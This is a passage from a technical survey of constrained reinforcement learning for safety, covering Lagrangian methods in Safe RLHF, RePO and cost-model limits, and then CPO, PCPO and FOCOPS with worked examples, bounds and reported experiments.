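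D(λ) = β · E_x ln E_{y∼π_ref} exp((R − λ(C − d))/β).

Both expectations are over prompts and the reference model's responses, which are available from the start. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, and minimised D. They then trained the language model once on R − λC with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a model to preference pairs without a reinforcement learning loop.

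They repeated this for eight required safety improvements, from −1.4 to 5.4 on the cost model's scale. The trained models' improvements closely matched the predictions and nearly met the constraints. Huang and colleagues also report that, at any given level of helpfulness, their models were the safest of those compared, including the released Beaver-v1. These results suggest that updating λ during training is not essential, although they also replaced PPO with DPO.

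The method needs many samples per prompt. At β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another after the penalty gets about 22,000 times its weight, so a few responses can dominate the estimate. This probably explains why Huang and colleagues found that λ came out too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially under strict limits. The number of prompts mattered less, and about 600 were enough for reasonably large safety margins.

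The formula also assumes that the policy can take any distribution over responses. Li, Ju and Shroff object in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) that a neural network may not reach the distribution the formula gives. An iterative method could then correct λ, but one-shot training can't. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining by using the same one-variable dual when the model generates its answers.

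### A cost model that the policy can exploit

Harm has to be estimated by a cost model, unlike collisions, which a simulator can count, and training favours responses whose cost the model underestimates. If the model scored "fast" at 0.8 instead of 1, the two-action policy would settle at p = 0.5. λ would not rise, because the estimated cost would equal the limit of 0.4 even though the true cost was 0.5.

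Huang and colleagues prove that the true violation is at most proportional to the cost model's error. But they average that error over the reference model's responses, so a large mistake on a rare response hardly affects it, even though training may make that response common. Dai and colleagues' repeated labelling partly guards against this, because each new cost model learns from the latest policy's responses.

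The cost model can also make the language model less helpful by scoring safe answers as unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that learned cost models react to trigger keywords and can make this error. It proposes training the cost model on absolute safety labels and replacing the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) evaluated models with both a cost model and GPT-4. A released Safe RLHF model's share of safe responses was 47 percentage points higher than Alpaca-7B's according to the cost model, but only 27 points higher according to GPT-4. Exploitation of the cost model could produce this gap, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the two evaluations used largely different prompts.

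### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on average cost can allow unsafe responses, because safe ones offset them. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. They give the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the pair meets a limit of zero although the second response is unsafe.

This problem differs from that of rare, costly episodes in robot navigation, where a safe episode contributes zero cost. Here a safe response has a negative cost that offsets the cost of harmful ones, and the offset keeps growing long after the response has stopped becoming meaningfully safer. Lowering one response's cost from −5 to −10 reduces an estimated risk of harm that was already below 1%, yet it allows another response's cost to rise from 0 to 5, where harm is almost certain, without raising the average.

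Peng and colleagues started one training run from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with a constraint on average cost did not make the model safer. Another run, starting from an average cost near zero, gave results consistent with this.

Rectified policy optimisation (RePO) replaces C with max(0, C) and requires its average to be zero, which is possible only if every response is safe. It splits each batch by the sign of the cost. Safe responses contribute only their reward objective to the update, and unsafe ones contribute reward minus λ times cost, all divided by 1 + λ. After each batch, λ grows by a multiple of the average rectified cost, up to a cap, and it never falls.

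This λ is a growing penalty rather than a true multiplier. The rectified cost cannot be negative, so the Slater condition fails, as it does for a limit of zero collisions. A standard language model also gives every token some probability, so it can't rule out every harmful response. RePO can make such responses rarer, and the results below show by how much.

| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
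|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Llama results show most clearly how low-cost responses can offset unsafe ones in the average. Safe RLHF's average cost was far below zero, but nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe even by the cost model's own scores. The Llama comparison is also fairer than the Alpaca-7B one, because Peng and colleagues trained the models for both methods themselves. For Alpaca-7B, they used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had released.

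*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. It lines up the two distributions quantile by quantile, adds up the gaps wherever the trained model's cost is lower, and requires the total to reach a threshold. It still enforces this with a multiplier, and it reports responses that are less harmful than Safe RLHF's and competitive in helpfulness.

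As written, however, the constraint omits any quantile where the trained model is worse. Suppose the reference model's cost is 2 for 90% of responses and 5 for the rest, and training changes these to −2 and 20. The total gap is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which satisfies a threshold of 3 even though the cost of the worst tenth has quadrupled. Chittepu and colleagues also allow different weights on the quantiles, and with all the weight on the worst tenth, this model would fail the constraint.

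Another way to prevent offsetting is to count violations. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents under several spending budgets, with a separate multiplier for each. A multiplier rises when the share of runs that exceed its budget is above a set rate. A run far under budget counts the same as one barely within it.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses an augmented Lagrangian in supervised fine-tuning to give each training example its own constraint and multiplier. This is harder in reinforcement learning because the policy keeps producing new responses, whereas the examples in supervised fine-tuning are fixed.

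A trained model may still exceed even a limit on its average harmfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the model is to meet its limit.

### Whether the oscillation persists

Li and colleagues argue that standard primal-dual updates can still oscillate with a KL penalty, because the Lagrangian remains linear in λ, but their example of divergence has no KL term. In the two-action example, the penalty damps the swings. With β = 0.1, exponential policy updates and a step size of 0.1 for both variables, swings near the solution halve about every 180 updates. If the step size exceeds about 0.42, the swings grow.

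Direct evidence from language models is harder to find, partly because training runs can be short. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) plots λ over 20 updates, starting from a model already trained at λ = 2. The multiplier rose while the cost was above the limit and fell once it was below. This could be the start of an oscillation or a single correction on the way to a stable value. Twenty updates would not be enough to tell, since a full cycle in the damped two-action example takes about 130.

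Li and colleagues address this by taking optimistic steps in both the policy and λ, as OPG-PD does. They prove that the last iterate converges to the optimum if the policy can represent any distribution over responses. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves polynomial convergence rates for two algorithms that need no reward model, and describes the evidence for earlier approaches as purely empirical.

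Other recent work adapts the multiplier to newer training methods and other costs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops PPO's value network and scores each response against others to the same prompt. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds multipliers to GRPO and normalises them to keep training stable. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average length of a model's answers, using the ordinary multiplier update with a cap on λ. Length can be measured exactly, so the policy has no cost-model errors to exploit.

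Most of this work aims at a safe final model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to meet the harmlessness limits with high probability. This includes the slightly altered policies run only to collect human feedback. The algorithm builds on interior-point methods, which keep the policy strictly inside the limits.

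## How Constrained Policy Optimization solves for the limit at every step

Primal-dual methods adjust the penalty on cost according to the costs of earlier policies. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead predicts a new policy's cost before the agent runs it. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current policy and have a predicted cost within the limit. CPO aims to stay close to the limit at every update, and how well it does so depends on the accuracy of its predictions.

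### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

The prediction starts from an exact identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where A_C is the cost advantage under π. The average runs over the states and actions of π′, weighted by discounted frequency. At each step, the new policy adds or saves A_C compared with following the old one, and dividing by 1 − γ turns this average into a total.

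The agent has no data on which states a candidate policy π′ would visit. CPO therefore averages over the states that the current policy π visited and reweights the recorded actions by π′(a|s)/π(a|s). This gives the surrogate cost, and CPO computes the surrogate reward the same way. Both match the true values to first order in the policy parameters, so they are accurate for small enough policy changes.

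Achiam and colleagues then bound the error for larger changes. The surrogate is wrong only because the two policies visit different states. Its error is therefore at most the total shift in state frequencies times ε_C/(1 − γ), where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The shift in state frequencies is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times D_TV, which is half the summed difference in action probabilities, averaged over the states π visits. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears again because one changed action can send the agent to different states for the rest of the episode. Together,

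J_C(π′) ≤ surrogate cost of π′ + 2γ ε_C D_TV / (1 − γ)².

By Pinsker's inequality, D_TV is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the average KL divergence. Capping the KL divergence therefore also caps the error in the predicted cost. The same argument gives a lower bound on the new policy's reward.

Earlier bounds of this kind depended on the largest change in behaviour at any state. TRPO and similar algorithms limit only the average change, so those bounds did not cover their updates.

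### The guaranteed update and the practical one

The bound suggests a safe update that adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost and requires the sum to be at most d. If the first policy is feasible and the estimates are exact, every later policy is feasible too, and reward never falls. Achiam and colleagues describe this update but do not use it, because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1.

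With γ = 0.99 and ε_C held at 0.1, the worst-case error is 1,400 times the square root of the KL divergence. If the current policy's cost is 5 below the limit and the predicted cost does not change, the KL divergence can be at most about 0.000013 to keep the worst-case cost within the limit, nearly 800 times smaller than the 0.01 used in the 2017 experiments.

CPO drops the error term and uses a trust region. Its update is

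maximise the surrogate reward, subject to surrogate cost ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ.

This allows much larger steps, but the new policy's true cost may now exceed d.

### What the worst-case bound is worth

Substituting the trust region's cap into the error bound gives the guarantee for a CPO update:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. At γ = 0.995, the value used in the 2017 experiments, the permitted excess is about 563 and the maximum possible cost is 200. An ε_C of 0.1 is a modest choice, since ε_C is a maximum over all states, including those right beside a hazard.

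Much of the slack comes from the bound on state frequencies. With the first set of numbers, this bound allows a total shift of 14, although two probability distributions can differ by at most 2. Using 2 instead lowers the permitted excess from 140 to 20. This does rule out some violations, but 20 is still large compared with the limits in the experiments, which ranged from 0.1 to 10.

A smaller trust region also tightens the bound, but δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller to bring the excess in the original formula down to 1. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that the bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ shrinks too. Halving 1 − γ roughly quadruples the permitted excess, so δ would have to fall to about a sixteenth of its value to compensate. They add that the bound excludes error from estimating costs and advantages from sampled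 episodes.

CPO's steps may still work well when the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. TRPO has a similarly weak guarantee for reward, and its updates usually improve the policy anyway. But only experiments then support the claim that CPO nearly satisfies the limit at every update. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) states that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction with infinitely many samples. This is too strong, because perfect estimates would remove the sampling error, but the surrogate would still average over the old policy's states rather than the new policy's.

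The reward guarantee also has a gap. It relies on the current policy being feasible, so that the update can do no worse than keep that policy. If the current policy is infeasible, reward can fall by more than the bound. Monotonic improvement in reward holds only for the smaller-step update that CPO replaced, although *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and some other later papers attribute it to CPO.

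### Solving for the step

A policy network has thousands of parameters, so even the practical update is too expensive to solve exactly. CPO simplifies it near the current parameters. Let x be the change in parameters, g the gradient of the surrogate reward, b the gradient of the surrogate cost, and c = J_C(π_k) − d the current excess. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at x = 0, so its leading term is quadratic. The problem becomes

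maximise gᵀx, subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where H is the Fisher matrix from the natural policy gradient.

This problem is convex. Its dual has one multiplier for each cost limit and one for the trust region, however large the network is. With a single cost, call the cost multiplier λ and the trust region's multiplier κ. The solution is

x = H⁻¹(g − λb) / κ,

which is a natural gradient step on the Lagrangian. What distinguishes it from a primal-dual step is that λ comes from solving the small problem. Write q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. When both constraints bind,

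κ = √((q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s)) and λ = (r + κc)/s.

The smallest step that reaches the cost boundary uses a KL divergence of c²/(2s). If this is more than δ, the policy can't reach the boundary in one step. When the policy is below the limit, CPO then ignores the cost and takes a TRPO step. When it is above the limit, the problem has no solution.

When the boundary is within reach and the limit binds, one part of the step moves the predicted cost exactly to d. The other part uses the rest of the KL budget to raise reward without changing the predicted cost.

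Suppose, for example, that a policy has two parameters, the reward gradient is (1, 1), the cost gradient is (0, 1), H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.01. Raising the first parameter increases only reward, while raising the second increases reward and cost equally. The longest permitted step is √0.02, or about 0.14.

| Current excess | λ | Step | Change in reward | Predicted excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
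| −0.2 | 0 | (0.10, 0.10) | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | (0.14, 0) | +0.14 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | (0.10, −0.10) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 8 | (0.02, −0.14) | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.2 | No solution | (0, −0.14) | −0.14 | 0.06 |

λ responds to the current excess alone. It is zero until the limit is about one step away, and it grows without bound as the excess approaches the most that one step can remove. An ordinary multiplier with a learning rate of 0.1 would rise by only 0.01 after an excess of 0.1.

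### Line search

The step is optimal for the simplified problem, which only approximates the surrogates as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic. CPO therefore tests the step and shortens it until the sampled surrogate cost and the KL divergence satisfy the constraints of the practical update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes a test that also checks the predicted reward.

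This backtracking line search corrects errors made in simplifying the surrogates, but not errors in the surrogates themselves. It uses the same data that produced the step, so if the batch happened to contain few collisions, the step looks safe in both calculations. It also can't show which states the new policy will visit, because the agent has not yet run that policy.

### Recovery steps

When no permitted step is predicted to reach the limit, as in the table's last row, CPO takes a recovery step:

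x = −√(2δ/s) · H⁻¹b.

This step gives the largest predicted reduction in cost that the trust region allows, without using the reward gradient. A line search follows as usual. Achiam and colleagues justify the direction as the limit of the ordinary step as the set of permitted solutions shrinks to nothing. In the table, the ordinary step at an excess of 0.14 already points almost entirely towards lower cost.

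Recovery can be slow and can undo much of what the agent has learned. In the two-parameter example, a policy whose cost exceeds the limit by 1 needs seven recovery steps to come within reach of the limit, and its reward falls by about 1. Every policy run during recovery violates the limit.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a 2025 work on an average-reward algorithm related to CPO, mixes the reward gradient into the recovery step to preserve more of the reward. This can make the safety cost fall much more slowly. In the example, an equal mixture of the two directions would lower the predicted cost by only 0.02 per step instead of 0.14, although it would also raise reward by 0.03.

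Tangri and Calliess extend the recovery rule to limit the probability that an episode exceeds the cost limit. Their algorithm first restores the limit on average cost, then reduces a bound based on the average and variance of episode costs, and pursues reward only when it can meet both constraints. This addresses the weakness of limits on averages, but they state that none of the algorithm's three kinds of step guarantees that this probability stays within its limit.

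### Why papers disagree on whether CPO is primal

CPO calculates a multiplier at every update, but most of the literature does not treat it as an ordinary primal-dual method. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both classify it as primal. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, list it among the primal-dual approaches. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) puts it in a separate class of "feasible region" methods.

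The disagreement is about what counts as having a multiplier. Xu and colleagues define primal methods as those that introduce no dual variables, so CPO does not qualify, because its solver uses two. But they also describe primal-dual algorithms as alternating policy updates with gradient-type updates of the multiplier, and CPO has no such multiplier update. Achiam and colleagues base the distinction on whether multipliers are stored between updates, and CPO computes its multipliers from scratch each time.

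Whether a method stores λ between updates is the more useful test because it predicts behaviour. CPO computes λ afresh at each update, so it needs no starting value or learning rate for λ, and λ cannot lag behind a sudden violation or stay high after one has ended. But CPO also cannot correct a persistent error. If each new policy's safety cost is 1 higher than predicted, every update aims for the limit and ends up 1 above it. A stored multiplier would keep rising until the excess disappeared.

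### The two-action example

In the two-action example, γ is 0, so the worst-case excess is also 0. The surrogate cost is exactly p. With p as the only parameter and δ = 0.01, one update can change p by about √(0.02 p(1 − p)), which is 0.057 at p = 0.2 and 0.071 at p = 0.5.

Starting from p = 0.2 with exact cost estimates, CPO moves to 0.26, 0.32, 0.38 and then 0.4, where it stays without ever exceeding the limit. Starting from p = 0.5, the excess of 0.1 is too large to remove in one step, so CPO takes a recovery step to about 0.43 and reaches 0.4 at the following update. At the limit, the solver gives λ = 1, which is the best multiplier. The ordinary primal-dual updates circled this solution, but CPO includes the limit as a constraint when it computes each step.

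If every cost estimate is 0.05 too low, CPO starting from p = 0.2 settles at p = 0.45, and every later policy violates the limit. If the estimates are 0.05 too high, it settles at 0.35 and earns 0.05 less reward. A constant error like this would affect a primal-dual method just as much.

Random measurement errors, typically about 0.05 with 100 episodes per update, cause a problem more specific to CPO. Whenever the trust region permits, CPO moves p by exactly the measured distance to the limit, so the next policy misses the limit by the full error in the latest measurement. About half the policies end up above the 0.4 limit. A primal-dual method with a small learning rate would spread each error over many updates.

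### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on three simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the agent earned reward for moving quickly around a large circle but incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip. For the ant, the circle had a radius of 10 and the strip extended 3 units either side of the centre. In the Gather task, the agent earned 10 for each apple and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. They ran every combination of robot and task except the humanoid in Gather, with five seeds for the point mass and ten for the others.

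"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with a primal-dual baseline that used the same trust region and line search but kept a stored multiplier. It tested learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for the multiplier and reported results for 0.01, which worked better. Ordinary TRPO exceeded the limit on every task, which confirmed that the limits mattered.

CPO kept the cost close to its limit on all five tasks, and almost exactly at the limit on the two point-mass tasks. The baseline usually met the limit by the end of training but over- or under-corrected on the way. In Ant-Circle, the baseline roughly satisfied the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost spiked because the multiplier that suited the old behaviour was too small for the new one. This spike is the clearest evidence for recalculating λ. CPO controlled the cost better without losing reward.

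In another test on the point-mass tasks, the baseline's multiplier started at 1,000. The policies then satisfied the limit but could earn substantially less reward. This result is limited evidence about adaptive multipliers, because the test in effect compared CPO with a fixed weight near 1,000. Point-Circle had a limit of 5, so even at zero cost the multiplier could fall by only 0.05 per update and would have needed 20,000 updates to reach zero. In Point-Gather, with a limit of 0.1, it would have needed a million.

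Other runs used fixed weights of 1, 5 and 50. In Ant-Circle, policies trained with a weight of 1 pursued reward and accumulated massive costs, while those trained with a weight of 5 avoided cost and never learned to earn reward. A useful weight may exist between 1 and 5, but a designer would have to search for it.

### Cost shaping and what the curves show

Most of the published curves show a stricter cost than the one the designer wants to limit. To leave a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues added to each step's cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. They call this cost shaping. The added term is never negative, so a policy that keeps the shaped cost within d also keeps the true cost within d. The term also raises the cost before the agent reaches an unsafe state, which makes rare costs easier to learn from.

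The main comparison plots the shaped cost on every task except Point-Gather, where episodes lasted only 15 steps and had no shaping. A policy that tracks the shaped limit exactly stays somewhat below the true one. The baseline's spike in Ant-Circle violates the shaped limit, but the curve does not show the size of the spike in true cost.

In a separate comparison of true cost with and without shaping, shaping generally improved adherence to the limit and offset almost all of CPO's approximation error. Without it, CPO nearly, but not fully, satisfied the limit. The practical algorithm therefore needed a margin that its theory does not provide, and the size of that margin depends on a learned predictor and its settings.

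### Why CPO still violates limits

Milosevic and colleagues report that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit with high overshoot. They blame noisy cost advantages and a constraint that has no effect until the policy is close to the boundary. The two-parameter example shows the second problem. At an excess of −0.2, λ is zero and the policy takes a full step for reward, half of which goes towards higher cost. The step changes direction only when the limit is about one step away, which leaves little room for a bad estimate. Their own method, C-TRPO, starts to restrain the policy earlier.

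Errors in the cost gradient can be as harmful as errors in the cost. Achiam and colleagues found that one setting of their advantage estimator, which relied entirely on observed future costs and not on the value network, greatly overestimated the length of the cost gradient on the more complex robots, and the algorithm then took unsafe steps. An overestimate makes cost look easier to reduce than it is. In the two-parameter example, suppose the excess is 0.1 and the estimated cost gradient is twice its true length. CPO would lower the second parameter by 0.05 instead of 0.10, which removes only half of the excess.

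They fixed this by trying three settings, two of which worked. CPO therefore removes the learning rate for λ but requires more care in estimating cost advantages. Ray, Achiam and Amodei later found in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that CPO performed poorly compared with Lagrangian methods. Better tuning might explain this and some other differences between published results.

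### The cost of second-order steps

CPO also needs more computation per update than a PPO-based method. The size of H grows with the square of the number of policy parameters, so the ant's policy network, with about 4,500 parameters, gives an H with about 20 million entries. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists inverting such matrices as one of CPO's main drawbacks, and Belouadah and colleagues criticize second-order methods in general for the same reason.

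Like TRPO, CPO approximates H⁻¹g with the conjugate gradient method, which repeatedly multiplies vectors by H instead of inverting it. CPO has to do this for the cost gradient as well as the reward gradient, so it needs about twice as many of these products as TRPO. Stopping the method early saves time but adds another approximation error, which *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* lists with sampling error as a cause of infeasible policies. *CAPSULE* (2026) also cites the overhead of estimating the Fisher matrix and the harm that approximation bias and sampling noise can do.

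CPO is also harder to implement than PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost network and a one-line multiplier update to an existing algorithm, whereas CPO needs a constrained solver, a feasibility test, a line search and a separate recovery rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes CPO as more mathematically structured but more complex.

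## Projection methods: PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP

CPO handles reward and the cost limit in a single calculation, which has no solution when the limit is more than one step away. Projection methods split the update into two steps. PCPO and CUP first improve reward while ignoring cost, then move to the nearest policy whose predicted cost meets the limit. FOCOPS first computes an ideal policy, then uses projection to find the neural network closest to it.

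### PCPO's two steps

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, begin each update with an ordinary TRPO step. As before, g is the reward gradient, b the cost gradient, c the current excess cost and H the Fisher matrix. The reward step is

y = ηH⁻¹g, where η = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g).

The projection then finds the change in parameters x that is closest to y and meets the linearised limit c + bᵀx ≤ 0. The answer depends on how the algorithm measures distance:

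- **Euclidean distance between parameters:** x = y − max(0, (c + bᵀy) / bᵀb) · b
- **KL divergence between policies:** x = y − max(0, (c + bᵀy) / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b

If the reward step already meets the predicted limit, the maximum is zero and PCPO keeps the step. Otherwise it subtracts just enough of the cost direction to bring the predicted cost to d. Belouadah and colleagues note that PCPO enforces feasibility only after the reward step. This order does not by itself cause violations, because the agent never runs the intermediate policy.

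The KL version has the same form as CPO's step, H⁻¹(g − λb)/κ, but it fixes κ at 1/η, the value for an unconstrained step, which changes how far the policy moves. The table reuses the two-parameter example from CPO, in which the first parameter raises only reward, the second raises reward and cost equally, and δ = 0.01. H is the identity matrix, so both distances give the same result.

| Current excess | CPO step | Predicted excess after CPO | PCPO step | Predicted excess after PCPO |
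|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | (0.10, 0.10) | −0.10 | (0.10, 0.10) | −0.10 |
| 0 | (0.14, 0) | 0 | (0.10, 0) | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.10, −0.10) | 0 | (0.10, −0.10) | 0 |
| 0.2 | (0, −0.14) | 0.06 | (0.10, −0.20) | 0 |
| 1 | (0, −0.14) | 0.86 | (0.10, −1.00) | 0 |

When the policy is at the cost limit, PCPO takes a shorter step than CPO. PCPO uses part of its KL budget on a move that the projection then cancels, while CPO uses the whole budget on directions that leave the cost unchanged. The closer the reward and cost gradients are to parallel, the more of its budget PCPO wastes. If the cosine of the angle between them, measured with H⁻¹, is 0.99, PCPO's step is 14% as long as CPO's.

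When the cost is well above the limit, PCPO moves the policy much further than CPO does. At an excess of 1, PCPO reaches the limit in one update by its own prediction, while CPO takes seven recovery steps. That update has a KL divergence of about 0.5, 50 times the trust region's cap, so the prediction may be badly wrong.

In the two-action example, PCPO starting from p = 0.2 moves to 0.26, 0.32 and 0.38, just as CPO does. The next reward step would take p to 0.45, and the projection returns it to 0.4. In every later update, the reward step raises p to 0.47 and the projection returns it to 0.4. Starting from p = 0.5, the reward step raises p to 0.57 and the projection lowers it to 0.4 in a single update, whereas CPO took two.

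### What the guarantees cover

For the KL version, if the current policy is feasible, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues prove the same bound on cost as CPO's, which is just as loose here. They also prove that

J_R(π_{k+1}) ≥ J_R(π_k) − √(2δ) · γ · ε_R / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_R is the reward counterpart of ε_C. The proof rests on a property of projection onto a convex set, which cannot take a policy further from a point already inside the set. The current policy is such a point, so the new policy stays within the trust region.

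If the current policy is infeasible, δ in both bounds becomes δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b). In the table's last row, this raises the value from 0.01 to 0.51, so the permitted violation is about seven times as large. The Euclidean version has no corresponding bound.

"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" also derives where the updates stop, assuming a smooth objective and a convex constraint set. On the boundary, the KL version stops only where g is a non-negative multiple of b. This is the usual first-order condition for a constrained optimum, since no small move along the boundary would then increase reward. The Euclidean version stops where H⁻¹g is a non-negative multiple of b, which is a different set of points, so it can stall at a policy that could still earn more reward without increasing the safety cost.

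Euclidean updates can lower the reward even when the step is small and no eigenvalue of H is above 1, contrary to the same theorem. Suppose a policy is at the cost limit, with g = (1, 1), b = (1, 2) and H diagonal with entries 1 and 0.25. The reward step is η(1, 4). Euclidean projection turns it into η(−0.8, 0.4), which leaves the cost unchanged and lowers the reward by 0.4η. KL projection turns it into η(0.47, −0.24), which raises the reward by about 0.24η. With exact gradients and a small step, KL projection from a policy at the limit cannot lower the reward.

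The reward step and the projection can therefore undo each other, and the Euclidean version is more prone to this. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues saw it happen in a harder version of the Gather task, with a cost limit of zero. The Euclidean version converged to a policy with poor reward, and they concluded that its cost direction "destroys" the reward direction.

KL projection's weakness is that it needs an accurate H⁻¹b. On a traffic-light task, the KL version violated the constraint more than TRPO, which ignores the constraint. H was ill-conditioned, and ten conjugate gradient iterations gave a poor cost direction. Twenty iterations reduced the violations. Euclidean projection uses b directly and had fewer total violations on the tasks with larger policies, but its reward fluctuated more.

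### The PCPO experiments

The main comparison had six tasks. Four came from running Circle and Gather with both a point mass and an ant. The other two were traffic problems with fairness constraints. In Grid, the agent controlled traffic lights and could not keep any light red for more than seven seconds. In Bottleneck, it steered autonomous vehicles through a merge without slowing human drivers for more than ten seconds. The baselines were CPO and unconstrained TRPO, and the point-mass tasks also included a learned multiplier and a fixed penalty. Each algorithm had five runs per task.

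Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues report that PCPO averaged 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. At equal reward, it had 66 times fewer violations than CPO on the point-mass Circle task and 15 times fewer on Gather.

These ratios probably overstate PCPO's advantage because every algorithm used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in CPO's original experiments. CPO's recovery steps shrink with √δ, so they were a tenth of their usual length, but the length of PCPO's projection does not depend on δ. In the two-parameter example, CPO would need about 70 recovery steps at this setting to get from an excess of 1 to within reach of the limit.

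### FOCOPS

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, start from the same problem as CPO. CPO has to approximate this problem because it searches over network parameters. FOCOPS first ignores the network and lets the policy be any distribution over actions in each state. The problem is then convex, and its solution is

π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp((A_R − λA_C) / κ),

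where λ is the multiplier for cost and κ the multiplier for the KL cap. NPG-PD's tabular update has the same exponential form.

The second step fits the network to π* by minimising the average KL divergence between them over the states the agent visited. This amounts to maximising the average of (π_θ/π_k)(A_R − λA_C) minus κ times the KL divergence from the old policy. FOCOPS does this with ordinary gradient steps, so it needs neither the Fisher matrix nor conjugate gradients. It also skips states where the policy has already moved too far and ends the update when the average divergence exceeds δ.

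The exact λ and κ solve a small dual problem, but evaluating it requires the normalising constant of π* in every state, which is usually a high-dimensional integral. The practical algorithm fixes κ and changes λ once per round by the ordinary multiplier update, with a learning rate α and a cap on λ. This update omits one term of the dual's true slope, the predicted change in cost between π_k and π*, which Zhang, Vuong and Ross set to zero because the two policies are close. CPO uses that prediction to respond before a violation occurs, whereas in FOCOPS λ lags behind the cost. Practical FOCOPS is therefore a primal-dual method with a primal derivation, and it closely resembles PPO-Lagrangian with a KL penalty instead of clipping.

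FOCOPS also inherits the oscillation. In the two-action example, each round multiplies the odds of "fast" by exp((1 − λ)/κ). With κ = 1.5, α = 0.1 and starting values p = 0.5 and λ = 1, p keeps swinging between about 0.3 and 0.5 in cycles of about 50 rounds. *e-COP* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports oscillation in FOCOPS and counters it in its own algorithm with a quadratic penalty, as an augmented Lagrangian does.

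FOCOPS also uses CPO's safety bound, which applies to π* with the exact multipliers. The bound does not cover the fitted network, and the fitting step does not enforce the limit.

FOCOPS nevertheless performed well in experiments. In six tasks, simulated robots had to walk under a speed limit of half the speed of an unconstrained PPO agent. Over ten seeds, FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on five of the tasks. On the sixth, HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more but exceeded the limit by nearly 9%. FOCOPS met the limit on four tasks and exceeded it by at most about 3% on the other two. On Ant-Circle, where every algorithm's cost was close to the limit of 50, FOCOPS earned a reward of 966, compared with 637 for PPO-Lagrangian and 391 for CPO.

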